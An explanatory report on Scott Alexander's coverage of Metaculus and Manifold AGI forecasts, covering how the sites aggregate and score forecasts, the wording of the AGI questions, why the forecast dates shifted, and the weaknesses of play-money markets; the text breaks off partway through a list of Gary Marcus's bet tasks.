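# Scott Alexander's commentary on Metaculus and Manifold AI forecasts

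## Scott Alexander, Metaculus and Manifold: how the forecasts are made and why he reports them

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, on subjects including medicine, reasoning, politics and artificial intelligence. In an occasional series called Mantic Monday ("mantic" means having to do with prophecy), he reports and discusses current forecasts from websites that combine many people's views about a future event into a single probability or date. This report is mainly about two of these sites, Metaculus, where users enter their forecasts directly, and Manifold, where they bet play money. Instalments go back at least to 2022, and Scene Wiki's *Manifold Markets*, an index of the blog's posts that mention Manifold, lists them up to 3 March 2026. The best-known AI forecasts he has covered are Metaculus's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI),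 which loosely means an AI with the breadth of a human mind.

Alexander also takes part in the field he reports on. He runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus. The 2025 round had 2,975 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, and the 2026 round has a $10,000 prize pool and questions from his readers, as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast announced. His grants programme gave $10,000 to Metaforecast, a search engine for predictions, $5,000 to a Metaculus moderator to write questions and $5,000 to a wiki about forecasting, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, where he calls himself "just a poseur" in forecasting. The programme also funded Manifold. He suggested that Manifold lend users play money for long-term bets, which it then did, and they later ran a joint funding experiment that promised at least $20,000 to forecasting projects, as Astral Codex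 Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* recounts. He also co-wrote AI 2027 with four others, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers before the end of 2027. He therefore comments on AGI dates as an interested party, though anyone can look up the numbers he quotes.

### From many forecasts to one number

On a yes-or-no question, a Metaculus user enters a percentage. On a "when" question, the user draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. The site combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction. According to Metaculus, it takes each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. The Community Prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the weight on either side. The site leaves out bots by default.

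Metaculus illustrates the median with three forecasters who give 80%, 60% and 20%, which makes the Community Prediction 60%. If the third forecaster said 1% instead of 20%, the median would stay at 60%, while a plain average would fall from 53% to 47%. The same applies to dates. If the median is 2030, a forecast of AGI in 2150 affects the median no more than a forecast of 2045 does.

Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily. The forecast in place $n$, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 1,900 standing forecasts, roughly the number of people who have forecast on the harder of the two AGI questions, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. A few dozen people who update after a piece of news can therefore shift the published date even if nobody else updates. Metaculus also withdraws stale forecasts by default once 10% of a question's life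 has passed, but the AGI questions are scheduled to run for about 180 years, so this would take 18 years to have any effect on them.

Metaculus used to compute another figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better track records, but retired it in November 2024. It seems to have been only very slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best*, an analysis of Metaculus data, found that small groups of the best forecasters mostly did worse than the whole crowd.

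Metaculus forecasters earn points for accuracy, and in some tournaments cash. The points are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why this rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. If she enters 80%, she gains 68 points when it happens and loses 132 when it doesn't, for an expected gain of 28. If she exaggerates to 90%, she gains 85 or loses 232, and her expected gain drops to about 21. These are Baseline scores, which compare a forecaster with chance. Metaculus also uses Peer scores, which compare her with everybody else on the same question.

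Points can't be the main reason people forecast on Metaculus's AGI questions, because Metaculus averages a score over the whole scheduled life of a question and counts zero for any time left after an early resolution. The harder AGI question opened in August 2020 and runs to December 2199. If an AI met its criteria in late 2030, only about 6% of that span would count, so even a forecaster who had been right from the first day would earn almost no points.

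Manifold's probabilities come from trading. A "yes" share pays one unit of play money, called mana, if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.40 stands for a probability of 40%. A trader who thinks the true figure is 60% expects to profit by buying. Her purchases push the price up, and she has no reason to keep buying once it reaches 0.60. She doesn't need to find another trader, because an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side. When the program has little mana to trade with, even a small bet moves the price a lot.

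Manifold weights opinions by the mana behind them, and people who have bet well in the past have more of it. Metaculus moderators vet each public question and its administrators settle it, whereas any Manifold user can open a market and decide how it resolves. Some users copy Metaculus questions to Manifold, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the harder Metaculus question. It drew only 23 traders, and its price implied an "expected" date in 2036. That date is an average rather than a median, so a few very late dates can make it years later.

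### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, with different tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the weak AGI question on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original text, under which one system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person would find easy:

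- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this kind, with a silver medal for success in text alone.
- Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Here the system must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
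- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The word "unified" in the rules excludes a bundle of specialised programs. The system that plays the game should, for instance, also be able to explain its working on an SAT problem. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

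Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the business school professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. But he credited the passes to three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests.

The harder one is the general AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August 2020. Alexander quotes its rules in full in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, as an example of how carefully Metaculus words things. Again there are four tests for a single system, but it is now enough that at least some humans can pass each of them:

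- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions and try to expose the machine.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read.
- Average at least 90% across all the subjects in a large question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The version that Alexander quoted also set a floor of 75% in every single subject. That floor is missing from the February 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*.
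- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, counting only the system's top answer to each.

A demonstration or a credible claim by the developers can also settle this question, as can a committee of the author and two experts.

Neither question is about AI that can do all human work. The weak AGI tests include no physical tasks and nothing like a job, with months-long projects, colleagues and responsibility for the result. The general AI question adds a physical task, but only the assembly of one model kit. A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to nurse a patient or run a building site. Conversely, an AI that had taken over most office work would fail the general AI question if nobody had connected it to a sufficiently deft robot. A date from either question could therefore come years before or after the change that most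 readers understand by "AGI".

Alexander acknowledges the difficulty in the FAQ, where he asks whether an AI that beats people at most tasks but is much worse at a few would count as human-level, and jokes about which models are "the equivalent of" the Ferrari. He thinks people mostly stop worrying once the rules are this detailed. Some users still worried, and the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though only seven people had traded on it.

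In late October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, after years of large swings. The published range for weak AGI, which covers the middle half of the probability, ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so about a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated old predictions. But putting probability on past dates can also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the day the winning system was first described in public, and the judges may not recognise that system until later.

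### Accurate and canonical

Alexander published the FAQ in December 2022 and describes himself in it as a big proponent of prediction markets. He revised part of his case for them in 2026. He argues that an ideal market is accurate, meaning that over the long run it does at least as well as any other source. He argues that it is also canonical, meaning that people who trust different experts, or none, can all use its number as a common reference.

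Alexander argues that prediction markets are accurate because anyone who knows of a flaw in one can make money from it. Suppose the election forecaster Nate Silver gives the Democrats a 90% chance, and a share that pays a dollar if they win sells for 30 cents. If Silver has the better record, anyone can buy at 30 cents and, on average, triple their money. Buying raises the price until it reaches 90 cents, when there is no more profit to expect. So either the market already matches Silver or, as Alexander repeatedly puts it, "you can get rich quick". For evidence he quotes a 2007 survey by the economist Robin Hanson, in which markets did at least as well as weather forecasters, Oscar columnists and opinion polls, though he says he did not check each claim.

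A prediction market's errors get corrected only if correcting them is worth someone's while, and Alexander gives cases where it isn't. Futuur, a small cryptocurrency market, put the chance that humans would not reach Mars by 2024 at only 75%. He was sure they wouldn't, but the market held only about $100, and he would have had to tie up $100 for a year to win $33. He estimated that it would take about $85,000 to correct a slight lean towards Republicans on PredictIt, a political betting site that let each person bet only $850. If stocks return 5% a year, traders would also do better buying stocks than correcting a 4% error in a market that pays out in a year. The problem is worse for distant events, such as his example of AGI in 2050.

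The argument for canonicity is similar. If a Republican market gives the Democrats 10% and a Democratic market gives the Republicans 10%, a trader can buy the Democrats in the first and the Republicans in the second for 20 cents in total, and collect a dollar whoever wins. Such trades, called arbitrage, drive the two prices together. Bias and manipulation create the same kind of chance to profit. To test this, Alexander spent $200 worth of mana on a Manifold market about whether the company's co-founder would face a felony charge, and pushed the price from 5% to 95%. Other users returned it to 5% within an hour. If the price also reflects a better judgment of rival experts than readers can make themselves, a reader who can't tell which expert to believe should go by the price.

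Canonicity depends mainly on traders being able to move freely between markets that cover the same question and will settle it the same way. The felony test was also easy because everybody could see that 95% was absurd, whereas no one can see at a glance whether 2030 is the wrong year for AGI.

The argument fits Metaculus least well because, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points out, the site is not a prediction market. It sells no shares, so nobody can profit by correcting its AGI date or by trading on the difference between its date and Manifold's. Alexander groups Metaculus with forecasting tournaments, which he regards as part of the same toolbox as markets and prefers for far-off events. His method for those events is to score people on questions that resolve soon and then weight their long-range forecasts by the results. The Metaculus Prediction came close to that method. The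 Community Prediction, which the site now shows, does not weight by track record, though the 2021 scores suggest that little accuracy was lost in the change.

The remaining argument for crowd forecasts is the usual one, that individual errors cancel out. Metaculus says this holds only if the group as a whole isn't biased in one direction. Hundreds of resolved questions on elections and inflation can reveal a shared bias, but neither AGI question has resolved yet.

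## Why the Metaculus AGI date moved, and what he made of it

### The drop of April 2022

The weak AGI date had been around the 2040s for about a year before April 2022, when it fell to 2033 within about a week. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. Three results had just come out. OpenAI had presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Google had presented PaLM, a very large language model. Chinchilla, a paper and model from Google's sister company DeepMind, suggested that developers could get more out of the same computing power with a small change to how they trained their models.

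Alexander doubted that this justified such a large move. A single week of news had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to about 10. The new systems didn't seem to him like bigger advances than the first DALL-E or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. If each of those had halved the wait, almost none of it would have been left. He also pointed out that the date had already been 2033 in 2020, before it drifted later.

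Alexander also thought the date might have moved because of a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the dangers of AI that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read. Earlier that month the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written there that he now thought AI would probably kill everyone, and fairly soon. Alexander thought the post contained little new about timing, but it alarmed people, and he admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself. He worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, so that many votes provide little independent evidence. He said he didn't know whether that sort of thing moves forecasts.

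An earlier debate gives some idea of how much LessWrong can move Metaculus. In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the economy gradually. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year, whereas Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Metaculus forecasters gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance, down about 4 points since the debate. In a survey by a reader, Rafael Harth, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). So the debate probably affected the Metaculus forecast, but only slightly. Some forecasters may also have moved because they found Yudkowsky's arguments good, which would not be a cascade.

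The arrival of new forecasters is stronger evidence for Alexander's worry. On 12 April, when the weak AGI date had fallen to 2036, a commenter under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that some 60 people had joined the question in the previous few days, bringing the total to 354. The commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the new papers or were following the crowd, and pointed out that the date can fall without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. Metaculus's weighting makes this a serious possibility, because under the formula it publishes today, the latest 60 of 354 forecasts carry about 83% of the total weight. The newcomers' real share must have been lower, because some older users updated in the same days, but it could easily have moved the median by years.

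The 2033 forecast may still have been better than the previous one, in the 2040s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), a month before the drop, Alexander had linked an analysis of resolved AI questions which found weak evidence that Metaculus users expected too much progress. He also gave a counterexample. In late 2020 the crowd expected AI to write programs from descriptions by January 2027, and his own forecast was similar, but OpenAI's Codex did it in mid-2021. He suggested that forecasters underestimate how often an impressive prototype will satisfy a question's rules without being the great breakthrough they have in mind. Forecasters could make the same error on the weak AGI question, which relies on four specific tests.

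### Predictable changes of mind

Earlier in 2022, Alexander had suspected a different fault in Metaculus. The probability on one question about the war in Ukraine fell almost every day. If a stock did that, he reasoned, somebody would bet against it and end the pattern. He wondered whether the decline came from how Metaculus averaged forecasts, with a few new users a day entering 10% while old forecasts of 80% stayed in the pool.

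*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested the suspicion on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If Metaculus reacted too slowly, a rise one day would tend to be followed by another the next. On most questions the opposite happened, probably because forecasts with few participants fluctuate randomly. Only the largest questions had a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction (a correlation of roughly 0.1), and that tendency was gone after two days.

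In June 2022 Alexander linked to this test in Astral Codex Ten, along with Gregory Lewis's correction of what Alexander called "something I got wrong a few months ago". Lewis argues that a rational forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she may hold tomorrow, but that a small fall can be much more likely than a rise if the rise would be large enough to balance it.

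Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and is equally likely to happen in any year that it hasn't happened yet. The yearly chance is then $1 - 0.5^{1/10}$, or 6.7%. If the event doesn't happen in the first year, nine years are left, and the probability drops to $1 - 0.5^{9/10}$, or 46.4%. A forecaster should expect this drop in 93.3% of cases. In the other 6.7%, the event happens and the probability rises to 100%. The average is $0.933 \times 46.4\% + 0.067 \times 100\% = 50\%$, which matches her original forecast. Her forecast would therefore fall each year that the event didn't happen, even if she had made no mistake.

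A date can drift in the same way. If the median is always ten years ahead, every quiet year moves it one year later. That could explain a slow rise in the AGI date, but the actual rise was too fast. According to a commenter under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, the weak AGI date moved 15 years in 14 months, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. Forecasters must have taken something in those months as strong evidence against early AGI, and the commenter guessed that it was the lack of a GPT-4.

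Metaculus users also forecast how the AGI date itself would move. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first artificial general intelligence* (2020), 81 people forecast what date the site's top forecasters would give two years later. Their median was May 2035. The question closed on 26 April 2022, after the drop, and the top forecasters' date on 1 July was June 2030. Even two months beforehand, most of the 81 hadn't foreseen how much further the date would fall.

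### "Isn't impressive at all"

In 2023 Alexander reviewed the history of the weak AGI date in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. By his account, the date began at 2055, fell to 2033 because of GPT-3, rose 15 years for "approximately no reason", and then fell in April 2022 to its lowest point yet because of papers that confirmed what most people already thought. He found Metaculus users erudite and hard-working, but wrote that the result "isn't impressive at all". If the current date was right, the one from three years before had been 25 years off.

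The users he quotes disagreed about the last step. Tenobrus argued that confirmation also counts as news, because earlier papers had proposed a rule for how much models improve with more computing power, and PaLM removed some doubt that the rule would keep holding. TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the crowd had been "wildly out of line" before the drop and arguably still was. Alexander preferred the explanation of Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI and later co-wrote AI 2027 with him. Kokotajlo observed that people often change their forecasts because they have thought harder, and that they tend to do this thinking when something spectacular is in the news. He had left his own forecast alone for two years before returning to it that spring. If many others did the same, the drop reflected two years of postponed thinking, and Alexander was wrong to compare it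 with a single week of papers.

The essay slightly overstates its case when it says that the date stayed roughly level after the drop and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little effect. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that weak AGI was forecast to be a little over two years away. At about the same time, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave January 2026, compared with October 2042 a year earlier. The date had come forward by at least another seven years since 18 April 2022, though some of that fall came before ChatGPT.

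Alexander compared Metaculus with two other methods and found neither much better. The first was Katja Grace's surveys of hundreds of AI researchers. In 2016 the researchers predicted that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when asked about automating every occupation, they said 2138. In 2022 they expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT reached them all within three months. The second was a model by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which estimated when somebody could afford enough computing power to train an AI as capable as a human brain. Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would be less swayed by the news. Cotra's gave 2052 in 2020, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

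### Better than chance, but by how much?

For evidence on accuracy the essay relies on Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*. Vasco Grilo took 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions by the essay's count, 56 of them about AI, and asked how well somebody would have done who knew only how earlier questions in the same category had turned out. This imaginary forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of "yes" outcomes and two to the total. After 3 "yes" outcomes in 8 questions, the forecast for the ninth is 4/10, or 40%. Grilo compared the resulting Brier scores (lower is better) with those of Metaculus:

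| Questions | Laplace's rule | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0.210 |
| All | 0.247 | 0.122 | 0.127 |

Alexander had quoted the AI scores correctly in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023). The essay gives the improvement over the rule as 0.88 for AI and 1.25 for all questions, and describes the AI improvement as only about half as big. The correct figures are 0.088 and 0.125, and the AI improvement is 70% as big as the improvement for all questions.

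But those figures are for the now retired Metaculus Prediction. The widely quoted AGI dates come from the Community Prediction, which improved on the rule by only 0.038 on AI questions, compared with 0.120 on all questions. The loss of the Metaculus Prediction therefore seems to matter mainly for AI.

Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said that Metaculus's AGI forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Grilo replied that it wasn't obvious the forecasts should be ignored, but gave figures that partly support the critics. One year before AI questions resolved, the Community Prediction scored 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone gets by always entering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. Both scores are based on only 13 questions.

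Metaculus staff also answered the charge. They counted 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, and argued that this is far from guessing. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect to score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%, and such questions may be more common in AI. They also checked 88 questions with numbers or dates as answers, which are closer in form to the AGI questions. For these they used a score that, in effect, averages the Brier scores for every possible cut-off ("by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on). The Community Prediction scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

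This shows that the crowd knows something about AI. It is much weaker evidence about the crowd's AGI forecasts, because all of these questions had resolved by 2023 and none could test a forecast decades ahead. The staff also caution that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

### Ten to forty years

Given this poor record, Alexander asked whether he could have replaced his 5,000 words with "WE DON'T KNOW" in very large letters. He tentatively thought not. Even the poor forecasts had contained some information. In Grace's 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which it did. People also can't avoid forecasting, since anyone who thinks AI is more likely to surpass humans in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia already has a forecast. And he feared that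 people would use "we don't know" to cheat by going from "it isn't certain to be soon" to "it will be late", or the reverse.

Alexander concluded that society should plan for AI that can do anything humans can do to arrive 10 to 40 years after he wrote, between 2033 and 2063, with a wide margin of error on both sides. He called this the "canonical best guess" and warned readers against shifting it to correct for somebody's supposed bias, since the forecasters had already thought about their biases for longer than the reader had.

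His argument supports a broad range better than it supports the specific range he gives. Knowing that 20 years is likelier than 20 seconds or 20 millennia doesn't help anyone choose between 8 years and 15. He based the range on three methods he had just shown to be unreliable, and their agreement is weaker evidence if the people behind them read one another. His advice against private corrections still has some merit, because readers who wanted to correct the range disagreed about the direction.

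### The dates since then

The table gives the median on each question at different times.

| When | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
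| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | Metaculus (weak AGI page, general AI page) |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | May 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

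The forecast date for general AI was further off in April 2022. A commenter under *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) recorded a median of 2045 on 20 April, with an interquartile range of 2032 to 2067.

Since 2023 the dates have been much steadier than the ones Alexander complained about. The general AI date moved three years earlier after March 2023, but by June 2026 it was back almost exactly where it had started. The weak AGI date kept receding, and was about two years away in March 2023, December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. Alexander's essay mentions a joke known as Platt's Law, that forecasters always put transformative AI 30 years away, and the weak AGI forecasts look like the same habit on a smaller scale. They could also be an example of the rational drift that Lewis described. If forecasters believed throughout that there was a 50% chance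 of weak AGI within two years, they should have expected to go more than three years without it about one time in three.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Kokotajlo, his AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei all pushed their dates back in 2025, as Metaculus did. They may have reacted to the same evidence or to one another, so the question about cascades remains. But when Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward again in early 2026, citing Anthropic's rapid progress, Metaculus didn't follow at once. Its date for general AI stayed in 2033 until at least 20 June, then came forward by more than two years in about five weeks.

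In the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader fitted a straight line to the forecast dates for general AI and found that they were moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If that trend continued, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line starting in 2022 instead gave 31 October 2023. AGI had not arrived by either date, and the forecast soon stopped moving earlier.

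Internal consistency was one of Alexander's tests in the essay, and the newest forecasts do poorly on it. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI, which would be around January 2030. That is ten months before they expect general AI, which is a lower bar except perhaps in its robotics requirement. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people have answered the superintelligence question, but taken at face value, the three dates are in the wrong order.

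These dates also suggest that AI able to do anything humans can do may arrive before 2033, the early end of Alexander's range. Recent experience gives some support for an earlier date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and AI researchers had both underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The weak AGI forecast, however, was too early. The Decoder reported its date in 2023 as January 2026, and that month passed with the question still open.

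## Play money, few bettors and disputed wording

Nobody loses money when a Metaculus AGI date is wrong, and Alexander used to be very sceptical of forecasting without real stakes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), he wrote that Metaculus and Manifold had softened his view. American rules then kept most real-money prediction markets out of reach, so small projects had to use points or play money, and Alexander wanted to know what those reward.

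### Points and mana

A site can reward absolute accuracy, meaning how close a forecast comes to what happened, or relative accuracy, meaning how much better it is than other people's. If only absolute accuracy counted, anyone could earn many points by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow. Manifold rewards only relative accuracy, since traders profit only by forecasting better than the people they bet against. Metaculus rewarded both at the time, so that the first person to forecast on an empty question could also earn points.

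In a zero-sum system, one user's gain is another's loss. Fees make a market negative-sum, because the traders together lose whatever the site takes. Metaculus was positive-sum. On one question about Ukraine, a user stood to gain 58 points if Russia invaded and 32 if it didn't. This encouraged people to take part, but it also rewarded quantity. Alexander imagined Susan, a brilliant forecaster who researches each question for an hour, and Randy, who enters a gut feeling every ten seconds and so answers 360 questions an hour. If a perfect answer earns about 200 points and a lazy one about 50, as on the Ukraine question, Randy earns 18,000 points in an hour and Susan earns 200.

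Alexander conceded that the system somehow worked, since he knew that many people on the leaderboard were excellent forecasters. But he had never heard anyone mention their Metaculus score, and nobody had asked for his before deciding whether to trust him. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that tournaments with cash prizes used a different method, under which people could win only by outperforming other forecasters. Metaculus also planned to add tournament results to users' track records.

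Mana is closer to a real measure of skill, because a trader has to win it from somebody. Manifold also sells it, but ranks users by trading profit, so nobody can buy a reputation. But each bet uses up some of a trader's limited mana, which people may prefer to spend on something other than accuracy. Alexander asked Manifold users which of six books he might review would get more than 125 likes. Only 44% of his reviews had passed that mark, yet all six prices were above 44%. He guessed that readers were buying "yes" to vote for the books they wanted reviewed, and that nobody would lock up mana to correct them. Commenters pointed out that anyone who had bet "yes" could also like the review. Alexander thought Metaculus would have got this right, because forecasting there uses up no currency and many people would have entered a low number.

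A stranger case was "Whales v. Minnows", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) lists among the topics of Mantic Monday for 22 May 2023. A prolific user had opened a market on whether traders would hold at least 10,000 times as many "yes" shares as there were traders holding "no" shares. For every new person the minnows recruited to the "no" side, the whales had to spend mana on 10,000 more "yes" shares. The minnows got their friends to register, then paid people real money to join, and the whales found ways to cheat as well. Alexander wrote that Manifold is supposed to be fun, but "instead of having fun, you might choose to ruin your life". His account appears in Scene Wiki's *Manifold*, a collection of passages from the blog.

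Traders can use mana won in such a game to move the price of any other market, including those on AI. According to one frequent trader, the site's top trader at the time made half their profit from Whales v. Minnows. But that person still ranked third once Manifold stopped counting such profits, and the biggest winner later lost everything on bad predictions. Manifold has also started hiding markets of this kind.

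### Small bets and long waits

A constant-product market maker, a simple version of the program that quotes prices on Manifold, shows why a thin market moves so easily. The program holds $y$ "yes" shares and $n$ "no" shares, keeps the product $y \times n$ constant, and quotes a "yes" price of $n/(y+n)$. Suppose it starts with 100 of each, so the price is 50%, and a trader spends 50 mana on "yes":

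1. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 "yes" and 50 "no" shares, which gives it 150 of each. It can do this because one share of each kind always pays exactly one mana between them.
2. It hands over "yes" shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 150 "no" and 66.7 "yes" shares, and the trader gets 83.3.
3. The new price is $150/216.7$, or 69%.

With 1,000 shares of each kind at the start, the same bet would leave 1,050 "no" and 952.4 "yes" shares, for a price of 52%. Manifold uses a variant of this formula that allows opening prices other than 50%, but a bet still moves the price more when the pool is small.

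*A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes one such thin AI market. Traders quickly bid it down from 50% to 10% because they knew of no major statement due in the next ten days. On the first day only one user bought "yes", and bets of about 300 mana ($3) made the price spike. That user worked on AI, and the statement did come out. The small bets were right, but someone looking only at the price couldn't have told them from a prank.

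Tying up mana for years deters traders just as tying up dollars does. In 2022 a Manifold market gave the wrestler Dwayne Johnson a 9% chance of becoming president, which Alexander called inexcusably wrong. If a new user had bet their starting allowance of 1,000 mana against Johnson, the price would have dropped only to 2%, and the user would have earned 35 mana after two and a half years, or about 1.4% a year. Over longer periods the return is even smaller. A share that costs 90 and is certain to pay 100 in ten years earns $(100/90)^{1/10} - 1$, or about 1.1% a year, so a price can stay ten points too low even when every trader knows the answer.

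Alexander suggested that Manifold lend each user 10 mana, interest-free, to use in only one market. He calculated that if all of its roughly 200 users had bet their loans against Johnson, the price would have fallen to 1%. Manifold's team replied that Robin Hanson had instead suggested three currencies, for short, medium and long questions. Users would be able to spend the short-term currencies on longer questions but not the reverse. Manifold stopped its loans in 2024. The frequent trader thought they had mostly masked the problem by letting people bet more than they could afford.

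Loans don't help with questions about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. One critic of Manifold, who also uses Metaculus, complained that a few rich users had fixed prices at whatever level they wanted in some long-term markets, often those on extinction by AI.

Having few bettors doesn't explain every bad price, though. In February 2022 the largest market on Manifold put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 36%, while other sites gave 48% to 60%. Alexander bet against the low price, but it soon returned to its earlier level. He wrote that he had no explanation. Russia invaded later that month. In his later test with the felony market, the quick return to the old price looked like proof that traders correct errors, but in the Ukraine market traders had undone a correction in the same way.

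Real money doesn't guarantee good prices either. In June 2022, Astral Codex Ten compared three sites' forecasts of who would win the presidential nominations. Alexander thought PredictIt, with $13 million in its markets, looked good and Manifold, with 3,170 mana, looked "okay". Polymarket, a cryptocurrency site with $30,000 at stake, had several implausible candidates stuck at around 10%.

Alexander hasn't applied these points to the AGI date, but they can be applied to Manifold's little-traded copy of Metaculus's general AI question. In April 2026 its 23 traders put the expected date in 2036, three years later than the roughly 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus. But the difference between a mean and a median could account for the whole gap. If a crowd put 94% of its probability on dates around 2033 and 6% on 2090, its median would be about 2033 and its mean $0.94 \times 2033 + 0.06 \times 2090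 = 2036.4$. So the two crowds might hold the same view, or the 23 traders might have mispriced a question that will tie up their mana for years. Long tails can be hard to interpret on Metaculus too. When its users gave a 2% chance of more than 500 million monkeypox cases, Alexander wondered whether they meant it or whether a few people always enter enormous numbers.

The two questions may no longer be identical, because the Manifold copy still includes the 75% floor that the newer Metaculus text lacks.

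### Musk against Marcus

Exact wording is supposed to prevent arguments about what counts as AGI. In 2022 Elon Musk said that it might arrive before 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, disagreed and offered to bet. Alexander remarked that people who debate AGI can never agree on a definition and have to reinvent it each time. Marcus's version was a list of five tasks, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them before 2029:

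- Read a novel and answer complicated questions about it, for instance about its themes.
- Watch a film and do the same.
- Work as a cook in a kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free computer code from a description in ordinary language.
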